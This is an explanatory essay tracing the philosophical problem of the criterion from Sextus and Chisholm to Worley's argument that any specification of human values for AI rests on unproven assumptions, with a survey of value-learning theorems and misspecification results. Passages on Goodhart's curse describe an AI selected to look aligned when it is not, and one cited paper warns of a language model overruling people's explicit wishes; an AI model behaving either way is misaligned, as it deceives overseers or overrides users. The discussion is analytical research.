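# The problem of the criterion as an obstacle to specifying an AI's values

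## What is the problem of the criterion?

The problem of the criterion is a puzzle about knowledge. To tell which of our beliefs are knowledge, we seem to need a method, or criterion, for sorting them, but to tell whether a method sorts them correctly, we seem to need to know some things already. The puzzle came up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or interests, because a designer who wants a machine to follow people's values has to tell their real values from apparent ones. The designer can check a method for doing this only against values already known to be real. Between 2018 and 2021, Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes on alignment, argued that alignment inherits the puzzle and that any specification of human values therefore has to start from assumptions nobody can justify. Whether that follows depends on how one interprets the original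 puzzle, which philosophers have debated on and off since antiquity.

### The two questions

Most philosophers today know the problem through the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who gave a lecture on it in 1973. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, a reprint of that lecture, Chisholm (1982) separates two questions. Question A asks what we know and how far our knowledge extends. Question B asks how we are to decide whether we know, that is, what the criteria of knowledge are. Anyone who had the answer to one could hope to work out the other, but it is difficult to get either answer first.

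Chisholm borrows an illustration from Descartes. Bad apples in a pile infect the good ones, so it makes sense to throw the bad ones out. This is easy because we already know how a good apple feels, looks and tastes. Descartes hoped to sort beliefs in the same way, but we are still looking for the signs that a belief is good. Someone might recommend the procedures of science and common sense, which are to observe carefully and then reason by logic and probability. Chisholm thinks this is doubtless good advice, but he asks how we know that it is. The natural reply is that these procedures produce good beliefs, but to see that they do, we must already be able to tell good beliefs from bad, and a skeptic will then ask why we wanted a method at all. Using a second method to choose among methods doesn't help, because the same question applies to it too.

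The ancient name for this circle is the diallelus, or wheel. We know of it from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek skeptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to Kevin McCain's *The Problem of the Criterion* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Sextus presents it as a major issue between the Stoics and the skeptics of Plato's Academy. Sextus's own school, the Pyrrhonists, reached the problem by considering disagreement. People disagree about every subject of inquiry, and they need a criterion of truth to settle their disagreements. But they also disagree about the criterion, and to settle that they would need to know which beliefs are true, so the Pyrrhonists suspended judgment.

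Michel de Montaigne revived the problem in the late 1500s. He wrote that we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to check the instrument, and an instrument to check the demonstration. Hegel took up the problem in 1807, and Cardinal Mercier did so later in the century. Mercier wrote one of the two treatises that first led Chisholm to think about it.

### Chisholm's three responses

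Chisholm sees three ways to respond. The skeptic holds that we cannot identify what we know without first having criteria for knowledge, and cannot find the criteria without first identifying what we know, so we can do neither. The "methodist", Chisholm's own label, starts with criteria and uses them to work out what we know. The "particularist" starts with particular things we know and derives the criteria from them.

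Chisholm's examples of methodists are John Locke and David Hume. Locke held that a belief is credible only if it bears the right relation to the believer's sensations, and Hume proposed burning the library books that failed this test. Chisholm objects first that every methodist's criterion is both sweeping and arbitrary. Locke never explained how he arrived at his, and it is odd for a philosopher who wants to proceed step by step from experience to begin with so broad a generalization. Chisholm's second objection is that the test used by empiricists like Hume rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. If we apply it strictly, we know that certain sensations are occurring now, but not that there are trees, other people, or even a self that has the sensations. This objection relies on particularism, since we must already know which beliefs are good to object that the test rejects them.

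Chisholm's examples of particularists are Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and G. E. Moore. Reid compared a philosopher with a false principle to a traveller on the wrong road, who may go on without suspicion until the road ends in a coal pit. Chisholm imagines Moore raising a hand and remarking that if a theory implies he cannot know it is a hand, so much the worse for the theory. Chisholm may have read too much into Moore. Anderson (2021), in *G. E. Moore and the Problem of the Criterion*, argues that Moore answered only question A, because he thought nobody could give a general account of how to prove such propositions and saw no need for one.

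Chisholm does go on to question B. He says we can know that this is a hand without applying a test, and that once we have some cases of knowledge we can examine them and formulate rules. One of his rules is to trust the senses until something about a particular occasion gives reason to suspect them. Another, in its first draft, is that an event's occurrence is beyond reasonable doubt whenever a person evidently seems to remember it. He admits that this draft is too permissive, and he finds the further conditions it needs by looking at cases, as Aristotle did when he fitted the rules of the syllogism to arguments he already knew to be good or bad.

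At the end of the lecture, Chisholm concedes, in an often-quoted line, that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question," that is, by assuming the very point in dispute. Methodists and skeptics will tell the particularist that he has started in the wrong place, and if he tries to reason with them, he will be arguing in a circle again. Chisholm thinks skepticism still has no more to recommend it than the other two views. His one reason for favoring particularism is that "we do know many things, after all."

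Chisholm thinks we know the particularist's starting points, rather than guessing at them or taking them on faith. He counts some of them as certain, such as how things now seem to us and simple sums in arithmetic. He also holds that one state of mind can be objectively preferable to another as a matter of evidence, so that a person who prefers the worse one is mistaken. He admits that he cannot prove any of this to an opponent without relying on it. He therefore accepts that inquiry has to start somewhere without accepting that its starting points are unjustified.

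McCain is harsher, calling the particularist's starting point an "unfounded assumption". He argues that a particularist who offers reasons for the starting propositions has either replaced them with new ones, which need support just as much, or given up particularism. This is a good argument if support for a belief always consists of further reasons, but Chisholm thinks it does not. In his example, if a person wishes to be on the moon, it must be evident to them that they do, and they need no second belief to support this. However, McCain points out that "we do know many things" restates particularism more than it defends it, and Robert Amico complained in 1988 that Chisholm had given no independent grounds for preferring particularism. Chisholm answered that the problem "has no solution" and that particularism is better than its rivals because it at least lets one build a reasonable account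 of knowledge.

### Coherence and circularity

Chisholm's list may be too short. According to McCain, Cling counted eight responses besides skepticism in *Posing the Problem of the Criterion* (1994). The best known of the additions is coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and need no foundation. A coherentist puts neither question first. She starts with beliefs about both particular matters and methods, and adjusts each in light of the other. If she remembers locking the door but finds it open, she can trust her memory a little less or conclude that someone else has a key, depending on what else she believes. Philosophers call this procedure reflective equilibrium, after the stable state in which nothing more needs changing.

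It is not clear that this avoids begging the question. Cling's coherentist agrees with the skeptic that neither A nor B has an independent answer, which methodists and particularists deny. Other coherentists take no position on that, but they still begin with beliefs about what is true and how to tell, and the skeptic disputes that they are entitled to any such beliefs. By 2009, Cling had moved to a skeptical position. Earl Conee proposed starting from how things seem to us, without yet believing any of it. McCain thinks this may avoid begging the question, but with the drawback that a person could end up using reflective equilibrium to conclude that reflective equilibrium is a good method.

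In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) examines whether such a circle is harmful. Suppose you believe, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside the window. I look too and find that you are right. If I collect a large sample of such checks and 97 percent of the beliefs turn out true, I can infer that sense perception is reliable. This argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises, but I used my eyes to establish every premise. Using cameras would not avoid the problem, since somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. He thinks it plausible that we cannot avoid it for perception, memory, introspection or reasoning.

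Alston thinks the goldfinch argument can still justify its conclusion. An argument can do this only for someone who already has justification for the premises, so the goldfinch argument would be useless if a person needed a justified belief in the reliability of perception before any perceptual belief could be justified. Alston rejects that requirement. If a perceptual belief is justified when a person bases it on sensory experience in the usual way and has no strong reason against it, then the person can be justified in believing the premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion, and can reason from the premises to the conclusion. Alston adds that those who demand more face a regress. If experience cannot justify a belief without a justified principle to back it, then experience and principle together should need a further principle, and so on.

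On this account, the argument still cannot convince someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will not accept its premises. Nor can anyone achieve what Alston calls fully reflective justification, which would require showing that everything one relied on along the way was itself justified. He writes that we can tie down any particular belief as firmly as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. Alston thinks this limits what we can demonstrate but not what we can know, so he reaches roughly Chisholm's position by a more careful argument.

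The main objection is that this makes knowledge too easy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable gas gauge, but she does not know that it is reliable. Each time she looks at it, she forms two beliefs, such as that the gauge reads F and that the tank is full. After many readings, she notes that the gauge and tank have agreed every time and concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank. Every step in her reasoning is reliable, yet it seems absurd to say she has learned anything about the gauge. We could rule out her reasoning by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can get knowledge from it. But we also seem to need some knowledge of a source's results before we can know that it is reliable, and these two requirements together are the problem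 of the criterion. Philosophers who want to avoid skepticism mostly drop the first requirement and accept cases like Roxanne's. Sankey's *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium* combines Chisholm's particularism with a reliabilist account, on which a belief has warrant because a reliable process produced it.

### The regress, and other neighbors

The problem of the criterion is about which comes first, particular items of knowledge or the general standard for recognizing them. People often confuse it with the regress of justifications, which begins when someone asks for the reason behind a belief, then for the reason behind that reason, and so on. The chain of reasons must go on forever, circle back to itself, or stop at a belief that has no reason behind it. The regress can start from any single belief and need not involve methods. Solving it may leave the problem of the criterion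 unsolved. If some beliefs need no support, the regress stops, but someone still has to say which beliefs those are and how they can tell.

The two problems are still closely related. Montaigne put both in one passage. After describing the wheel of instrument and demonstration, he added that no reason can stand without another reason, and so we go backward to infinity. Cling, in later work, treats them as two instances of a single paradox. It seems that we can have reasons for a belief, that reasons need further reasons, and that nobody could have reasons if that required an endless series of them. These claims cannot all be true.

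The problem of the criterion may also not be a single problem. Chisholm moves between asking when we have knowledge and asking, with Montaigne, which appearances are true. These questions differ, because a person can believe a truth without knowing it. Amico thinks that Chisholm and Sextus were discussing different things. Richard Fumerton separates finding out which sources give us knowledge from defining what "knowledge" means. McCain suggests that there may be a family of problems, and takes from Cling a general form that covers them: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? The version current in AI alignment circles differs again. *The Problem of the Criterion*, an entry by Worley and Ravid on the discussion site Alignment Forum, describes a loop in which a criterion of truth has to satisfy itself, and particular cases play no part in closing the loop. A result about one of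 these problems need not hold for the rest. Abram Demski, who has also stated the regress formally, makes that complaint in a comment on Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021).

The moral version of the problem is the closest to specifying values. DePaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, replaces Chisholm's questions with two about conduct: which of our actions are right, and what are the criteria of right action? Someone who is sure that breaking a certain promise was wrong can reject any principle that would have allowed it, while someone who is sure of such a principle can reject the judgment that breaking the promise was wrong. The first person is a particularist in Chisholm's sense, which is unrelated to what Jonathan Dancy calls moral particularism, a view about whether morality depends on principles at all.

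Michael DePaul leans toward reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls had made the most discussed method in moral philosophy. Several of Rawls's critics thought moral theory could begin only from general principles, and they attacked him for beginning from particular judgments. DePaul replies that they missed what was new in the method, which lets a person begin from both and revise either. He grants, though, that the procedure Rawls published in 1951 did start from particular judgments alone. DePaul prefers a wide version that also includes philosophical beliefs with no moral content. But he claims no advantage over Chisholm on the main point. He writes in a note that anyone who tries to prove one of these methods correct will eventually have to beg the question against the others, and he does not exempt his own method.

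## How does Worley carry the problem over to AI alignment?

Worley is the founder and research director of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute, according to PhilPeople's *G Gordon Worley III*, and works on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He never sets out his argument about values in numbered steps, but his writings from 2018 to 2021 support this reconstruction:

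1. To align an AI with people, its designers have to pick out what people value.
2. People can be wrong about their own values and can hold values that conflict, so the designers need a criterion for telling real values from apparent ones.
3. The designers can check a criterion only by comparing its results with values they already know to be real.
4. They have no independent way of knowing which values are real, because that knowledge would have to come from a criterion that also needs checking.
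5. Therefore, every specification of human values starts from something its designers assume.

As a particularist, Chisholm would reject step 4 and let a designer begin from a value she knows to be real. The designer still could not prove it to someone who doubted it, and in that sense she would be assuming it. So step 5's conclusion leaves open whether the assumption is justified. Worley goes further in *The Origin of Uncertainty* (June 2026), where he writes that the only way to resolve the problem of the criterion is to make "unjustifiable assumptions".

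### Preferring missed successes to false positives

Worley (2018) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. He posted the paper as a preprint in July 2018 and revised it in August 2019, and a journal had published it by March 2020. His announcement of the preprint also launched his institute, and in it he said he thought alignment depended on key questions that researchers had examined poorly.

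Worley expects AGI to turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between, so some of researchers' mistakes can do far more harm than others. A false negative, believing that an alignment scheme will fail when it would have worked, delays the benefits of AGI. A false positive, believing that a scheme will work when it will not, could end in an existential catastrophe. Worley concludes that researchers should, other things being equal, accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. This conclusion depends on the assumption that rejecting a scheme only delays AGI. If a less careful developer built AGI in the meantime, rejecting a scheme that would have worked could also end in catastrophe.

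Relying on fewer assumptions is one way to reduce false positives. In the first version of the paper, Worley compares method A, whose success depends on five variables, with method B, which depends on four. If each variable independently had a 90 percent chance of coming out right, A would work 59 percent of the time and B 66 percent. But researchers cannot get rid of every assumption, partly because complete proofs can take too long to compute. A more serious reason, according to Worley, is epistemic circularity, which he describes as the problem that we cannot know anything reliably without first knowing something reliably. He cites Alston, who used the term more narrowly and did not accept that requirement.

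Worley calls particularism the least bad practical response. He means choosing a few propositions, reasoning as if we knew them reliably, and confining our doubts to them. Chisholm's particularist, by contrast, claims to know the starting points. Worley borrows Wittgenstein's term "hinge propositions" for his starting points and compares them to the axioms of a formal logic. He also relates them to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that has to give every hypothesis a weight before any evidence comes in.

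Since nobody can choose hinge propositions reliably, Worley treats them as "free" variables. He argues that we cannot choose them by how likely they are to be true, because "that likelihood cannot be adequately assessed." We can still choose the ones that would lead to the fewest false positives.

### Alice, Bob and the Golden Rule

Worley first applies this rule to the metaethical question of whether moral facts exist. The question comes up because an AGI needs norms. It needs some way of settling conflicts, because people's values are incomplete and inconsistent and clash with other people's, whereas an AGI will probably act as if it had one consistent set of preferences. It also needs normative assumptions to infer values from behavior, as a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann implies. The July 2018 preprint relied only on conflicts between values. Worley added the theorem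 in the revision, which broadened the argument to cover an AI that served one person with perfectly consistent values. Such an AI would have no conflicts to settle, but it would still have to infer what the person's values were.

Realists hold that moral facts exist, anti-realists deny it, and skeptics, in Worley's sense, leave the matter open. He thinks epistemic circularity prevents us from reliably knowing who is right, so he asks what would happen if designers built an AGI on each view and that view turned out to be false.

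Suppose the designers assume realism, but there are no moral facts. The AGI might never find anything to guide it, or it might treat some arbitrary principle as a fact. In Worley's example, it treats the Golden Rule (do unto others as you would have them do unto you) as a fact. Alice prefers cake to pie and wants no one else to eat cake. Bob prefers pie to cake and wants no one else to eat pie. If Alice ate cake and Bob ate pie, both would have everything they wanted. However, the AGI treats their preferences as incomplete and tries to complete them in a way that fits the Golden Rule. Since Alice wants others not to eat cake, the AGI infers that she does not want to eat cake herself. By the same reasoning, it infers that Bob does not want pie. If it acts on these inferences, both go without the dessert they wanted, even though no moral fact justifies that outcome.

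This is a reasonable warning against building an AGI that is certain of a false principle, but realism does not require such certainty. An AGI could assume that moral facts exist, treat the Golden Rule as a guess, and drop it when Alice complained. An anti-realist AGI could do the same harm if its designers had given it the Golden Rule as a fixed norm.

Worley also considers a case in which the designers assume anti-realism but the Golden Rule is a moral fact. Alice and Bob are the only people in this world, and both value fairness. The designers have programmed the AGI to adopt any value that everyone expresses, so it adopts fairness. One day Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. The AGI can be fair by letting both of them eat cake and pie, or by letting neither of them eat either. According to Worley, forbidding both desserts would happen to comply with the Golden Rule, and allowing both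 would happen to violate it. Because fairness is only a proxy for the Golden Rule, an AGI that follows fairness will sometimes violate the rule. Worley considers this failure milder than the one in which the designers assume realism, because moral facts, if they existed, would have influenced what people value, and the AGI would pick up some of their content by learning human values.

A skeptical AGI would start with fairness in either world. If the Golden Rule is a fact, the AGI can look for evidence of it and gradually give the rule more weight. If there are no moral facts, the AGI keeps fairness as a norm that further observation could overturn, so it does not override Alice and Bob because of something it thinks it knows. Worley therefore recommends that researchers assume moral skepticism and design AGI to assume it too.

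Whether skepticism beats anti-realism is less clear. Worley says the skeptical AGI might go against Alice and Bob's observed preferences and still satisfy their values better, because in a world with moral facts their values would include the Golden Rule, whether or not they knew it. But he also says we do not necessarily need to align an AGI with moral facts that contradict human preferences. If we don't need to, an anti-realist AGI loses little by missing those facts, and most of skepticism's advantage disappears.

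The example also assumes that an AGI should adopt whatever values everyone expresses, an assumption Worley does not rank. It does not follow from any of the three views about moral facts, so the designers had to supply it as an instruction before the AGI could learn a norm from Alice and Bob. A different instruction, such as to favor whoever wants something more strongly, could have led to different results. Worley leaves the comparison of particular norms to future research.

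Worley had made a different recommendation a few weeks before the preprint. In a draft online by mid-June 2018, *RFC: Meta-ethical uncertainty in AGI alignment*, he compared only two assumptions, that moral facts exist and that they do not, and recommended assuming that they do not. He linked this choice directly to the problem of the criterion. In reply to a reader, he explained that an AGI could still come to believe in moral facts, and that he only wanted alignment schemes not to depend on them. This is already close to what he later called skepticism, so his position changed less between the draft and the preprint than it appears.

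### Does the AGI have a mind?

Worley also applies his rule to whether an AGI will be conscious. Designers who assume that it will not be can work only on its algorithms and behavior. Those methods should work just as well if the AGI turns out to have a mind, so Worley sees little risk of a false positive. Assuming consciousness would also allow what he calls "philosophical" methods, which engage with how the AGI understands the world and what it values, but these will probably fail if it has no mind. The rule therefore implies that designers should assume a mindless AGI.

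Worley recommends the opposite because of Goodhart's curse, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Under Goodhart's law, a measure of success stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The optimizer's curse is that people who pick the best-looking of several options tend to be disappointed, since that option often looks best partly because they overestimated it. Worley argues that people who adjust an AGI's algorithm will select for changes that make it look aligned, and that an AGI inferring values from behavior will select for the model that fits the behavior best. He expects both procedures to diverge from what people really value. He concludes that designers should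 assume a conscious AGI and accept the greater risk of false positives, since they are unlikely to succeed otherwise.

Worley's conclusion fits badly with his own definition. An AGI that looks aligned when it is not is a false positive, so if Goodhart's curse is as strong as Worley thinks, methods that work on algorithms and behavior are not the safer choice. Worley also does not explain why philosophical methods would escape the curse. People would still have to judge from observation whether the AGI's values matched theirs, and they could end up selecting for the appearance of a match. In the July 2018 preprint, Worley used Goodhart's curse only against behavioral methods. He objected to algorithmic methods on the grounds that useful symbolic AI had proved too complex for programmers to write by hand, but he dropped this objection in the revision.

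The case also tests the claim that we should choose hinge propositions on grounds other than their likelihood. Let p be the probability that an AGI has a mind, b the probability that methods working on its algorithms and behavior succeed, and m the probability that philosophical methods succeed if it has a mind. If philosophical methods always fail without a mind, they succeed with probability p × m and are the better bet only when p × m is greater than b. If b is 0.3 and m is 0.6, for example, p must be greater than one half. Worley avoids estimating p by arguing that Goodhart's curse puts b close to zero, in which case even a small p may be enough. But this is also a judgment of likelihood, and it reverses the ranking by false positives. That ranking depends on p too, since Worley says the risk from assuming a mind is "proportionate with the likelihood that we do not build conscious AGI."

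Worley could answer that he only ruled out assessing whether a hinge proposition is true, and that Goodhart's curse is about whether a scheme will succeed. He also allows that uncertainty about minds may not be fundamental, because science might resolve it. This makes his position consistent, but it limits his rule, because counting false positives can't settle which assumption to make until someone has also estimated how likely the resulting schemes are to work. Worley offers no such estimate for the metaethical case. He did admit in the July preprint that skepticism makes alignment harder, since designers who adopt it can't ground their norms in moral facts.

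### From moral facts to purposes

By March 2020, Worley had shifted his focus from moral facts to the nature of values. Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, argues that building aligned AI probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of human values, though not necessarily of their content. He thinks we cannot trust an AI to discover this structure for us, because we would have to understand it well enough to verify the AI's answer, and we are currently too confused about values to do that without a high risk of error. This repeats step 3 of the argument, now applied to checking an AI's discovery. The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Charlie Steiner doubted that we need so much understanding in advance, and Worley described his position as conservative, meant to guard against problems that might not arise.

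Formal work on values mostly uses preferences, which rank options. Worley thinks preferences describe values at the wrong level. A general preference, such as liking cake better than cookies, can lead to inconsistent choices, while we can infer little from a preference tied to one moment about what the person would want in a new situation. Observers also miss preferences that a person has not yet acted on. Worley proposes that values are the inputs to whatever process generates a person's decisions, and that preferences are patterns we find in the resulting actions. His best guess is that these inputs are valence, roughly how good or bad an experience feels. He would model valence as the minimization of prediction error, the gap between what a brain expects and what it senses.

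This proposal would leave part of the problem to neuroscience but would still need a starting assumption. Researchers might measure a person's valence exactly without learning whether valence is what the person values. To find that out, they would have to compare their measurements with cases where they already knew what someone cared about. Worley notes that many models fit the same data, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is right.

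In January 2021, Worley took up the general problem in *The Problem of the Criterion*, an essay that shares its title with Chisholm's lecture. He imagines someone who wants to know what a sandwich is and settles on a precise definition that requires it to be exactly three inches tall. She measures one with a ruler, but then she has to ask how she knows that the ruler is accurate and that she is seeing it correctly. If she keeps asking, she eventually has to ask how she knows that anything is true. Worley thinks several well-known problems, including uncertainty about metaethics, are this same problem in another form.

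Worley also argues that methodism reduces to particularism, because a methodist takes a criterion on faith just as a particularist takes particular propositions on faith. He uses "particularism" more loosely here than Chisholm does. Worley thinks even skeptics beg the question, since they need some reason to prefer skepticism. If Worley is right, designers who write down a general rule for identifying values assume as much as designers who start from a list of examples.

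In Worley's view, people accept assumptions without justification because those assumptions work well enough for their purposes. He concludes that all knowledge is "ultimately teleological", or dependent on a purpose. He denies that this lets us believe whatever we want, because most people's purpose should usually be to predict what they observe. This gives a more general account of how people set the "free variable" of the 2018 paper. Choosing assumptions to reduce false positives becomes a special case, where the purpose is to avoid catastrophe.

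This account becomes circular when applied to learning what people value. If designers need assumptions to learn people's purposes, and purposes determine which assumptions they make, then they must rely on some values to identify any. Worley accepted this when he returned to AI in October 2021. He argued that learning an agent's preferences has the same form as the problem of the criterion, because the learner must already know something about what the agent prefers, or would prefer to prefer. And since people will build the AI, whatever method they give it will rest on what they care about.

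By late 2021, Worley's argument no longer needed moral facts. In 2018 he had gone from the need for norms to the question of whether any norm is a fact, and he located the circularity in that question. He later located it in preferences, where it would remain even if philosophers proved that there are no moral facts. The later argument depends much more on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which Worley takes to show that nobody can accurately learn an agent's preferences without making normative assumptions.

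## What does the argument mean for learning human values?

The theorem that Worley relies on limits how much an AI can learn about people's values from their behavior. Such value learning seems to offer designers a way around the problem, because nobody would have to write the values down. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an AI that watches a person and tries to work out both what the person wants and how well the person pursues it.

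### One behavior, three accounts

In the theorem, a policy is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, from −1 to 1. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the policy, π, and has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

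Suppose that a person always chooses tea over coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe for building three accounts of any policy, and for this one they come out as follows:

| Account | How the planner chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational, likes coffee | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
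| No preferences | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

An AI that accepts the first account will bring the person tea. If it accepts the second it will bring coffee, and if it accepts the third it has no reason to bring either. The third planner takes tea whatever the rewards are, so it is compatible with every possible reward function. This proves the general result that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

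This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose the AI has to pick a drink for the person, and the true rewards could be anything from −1 to 1. If it picks tea, tea might be worth −1 and coffee 1, a loss of 2 compared with the better choice. Picking coffee carries the same risk. The AI's safest option is to flip a coin, but in the worst case that still loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that in general, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

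More observations of the same kind do not help the AI choose between the accounts. If it starts out 80 percent confident in the first account, 15 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third, those figures will be the same after a thousand cups of tea, because all three accounts predict tea with certainty. The AI would learn more about the policy by watching the person choose between tea and juice, but someone could then build the same three accounts for the larger policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains.

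*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, compares this to a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could favor general relativity over the angels, and physicists can ignore the problem. With preferences the choice matters, because an AI that acts on the wrong account will act differently. A commenter on the post gives a less contrived case than the anti-rational tea drinker. One AI might infer that a man who drinks coffee every morning does not really want it but has trouble waking up without it. Another might infer that people really want heroin, since they would seek it out after trying it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it.

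### Why the simplest account is no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose that the shortest program for the person's policy is 1,000 bits long, and that turning an account into the policy, or the policy into any of the three accounts above, takes at most 20 more bits. No account can then be shorter than 980 bits, because adding those 20 bits would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits. Each of the three accounts takes at most 1,020 bits, so all of them are within 40 bits of the shortest possible.

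We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish an account of someone's values from its opposite. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the new account predicts the same behavior but gives the person exactly opposite preferences, and the reversal takes very little code. So even if the true account were very simple, an account with all the values backward would be about as simple. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account was a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the conclusion.

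Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that a realistic account has to record the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, and even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. This is decent evidence that the true account is complicated, but the problem with opposite accounts would remain even if it were simple.

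### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an AI needs assumptions about what counts as a person's real preference and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and relate the need for them to David Hume's point that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. But they prove only that these assumptions do not follow from the policy, so other evidence might still support them.

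They give an example of such evidence themselves. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat it, but Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be calling because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence convinces her that she will lose. These two motives give exactly opposite rewards for the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. To read a human brain that way, we would have to know what its parts represent. This evidence therefore also depends on assumptions, but they are about brains, and research could examine them.

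Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone. They propose to find a minimal set of these assumptions, build them into the AI openly, and let it infer the rest from data.

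### Which assumptions are enough?

Most later research on inferring rewards assumes that people choose rationally, apart from some randomness. This assumption rules out the anti-rational coffee lover but is not enough to determine what people want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work in economics and machine learning.

Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning and drinks a coffee there, and she values a reward one step in the future at 90 percent of the same reward now. The walk may be worth 0 to her and the coffee 2, so that setting out is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Or the walk may be worth 1.8, the coffee 0, and leaving the café without coffee −2. She behaves the same way in both cases, because setting out is worth 1.8 and having the coffee is better by 2 than leaving without it. But if the café closes, she has no reason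 to set out in the first case, while in the second she will still go for her walk. We can shift value between actions and the situations they lead to in endlessly many ways like this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a property of the model that no estimation method can remove.

According to Rawat and Rust, several kinds of further assumption are enough to determine a person's rewards. If researchers know how the person discounts the future and what the person expects each action to lead to, they can work out all the rewards from the reward of one action in each situation. Lee and colleagues did this in 2026 with readers of serial fiction, by assuming that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero. Researchers can also restrict the reward to a formula with few unknowns, or watch the same person in two environments that work differently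 enough. In the café example, they could watch the person again after the café closes.

Rawat and Rust call the assumption about a known reward "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit all of the person's past behavior and still fail to predict what they will do when circumstances change. Some predictions don't depend on which assumption researchers choose, and the method can be useful in practice. Google fitted a model of travelers' preferences to 110 million trips and used it to improve its route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent on its measure of quality. Choosing a route is a favorable case, though, because people's aims are fairly clear and they make few mistakes that a map service would need to distinguish from preferences.

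### How much does a wrong assumption cost?

No model of human behavior is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors about values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in behavior that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, better psychological models would lead to better value learning.

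Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when the rewards express opposite preferences. A reward of 0.01 for tea is close to a reward of −0.01, but an AI that maximizes one will do the opposite of an AI that maximizes the other. They also say that most real cases violate one of the favorable conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best.

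Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that if the AI is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the error isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5, where the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the person values a reward one step later at 90 percent of its immediate value, and the AI assumes 89 percent. The AI can't distinguish a reward function from the same function with large extra terms that cancel out at 89 percent. At 90 percent, extra terms of around 1,000 leave about 10 uncancelled, which is far more than a real reward of 1. A small error about what actions lead to has the same effect. An error about how randomly the person chooses doesn't, at least in the two standard models that include randomness.

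These results are about guarantees, so an AI with a slightly wrong model may still do well in a particular case. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is kept, but this would be another assumption about what people value. They also recommend combining behavioral data with other sources and examining the learned rewards before relying on them.

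Much current training relies on people's ratings of an AI's answers and usually assumes that raters' level of rationality is constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies the assumed level according to the biases detected in the feedback. In the experiments, this improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. The result is encouraging for Armstrong and Mindermann's approach, since it means a rough normative assumption can be better than a neat but false one. The paper also warns of paternalism, because a language model may overrule what people explicitly told it.

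### Do designers need a theory of values?

Worley called in 2020 for a precise understanding of human values. Rohin Shah replied that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him. He thought it would be broadly fine if AI systems were like his friends but superintelligent.

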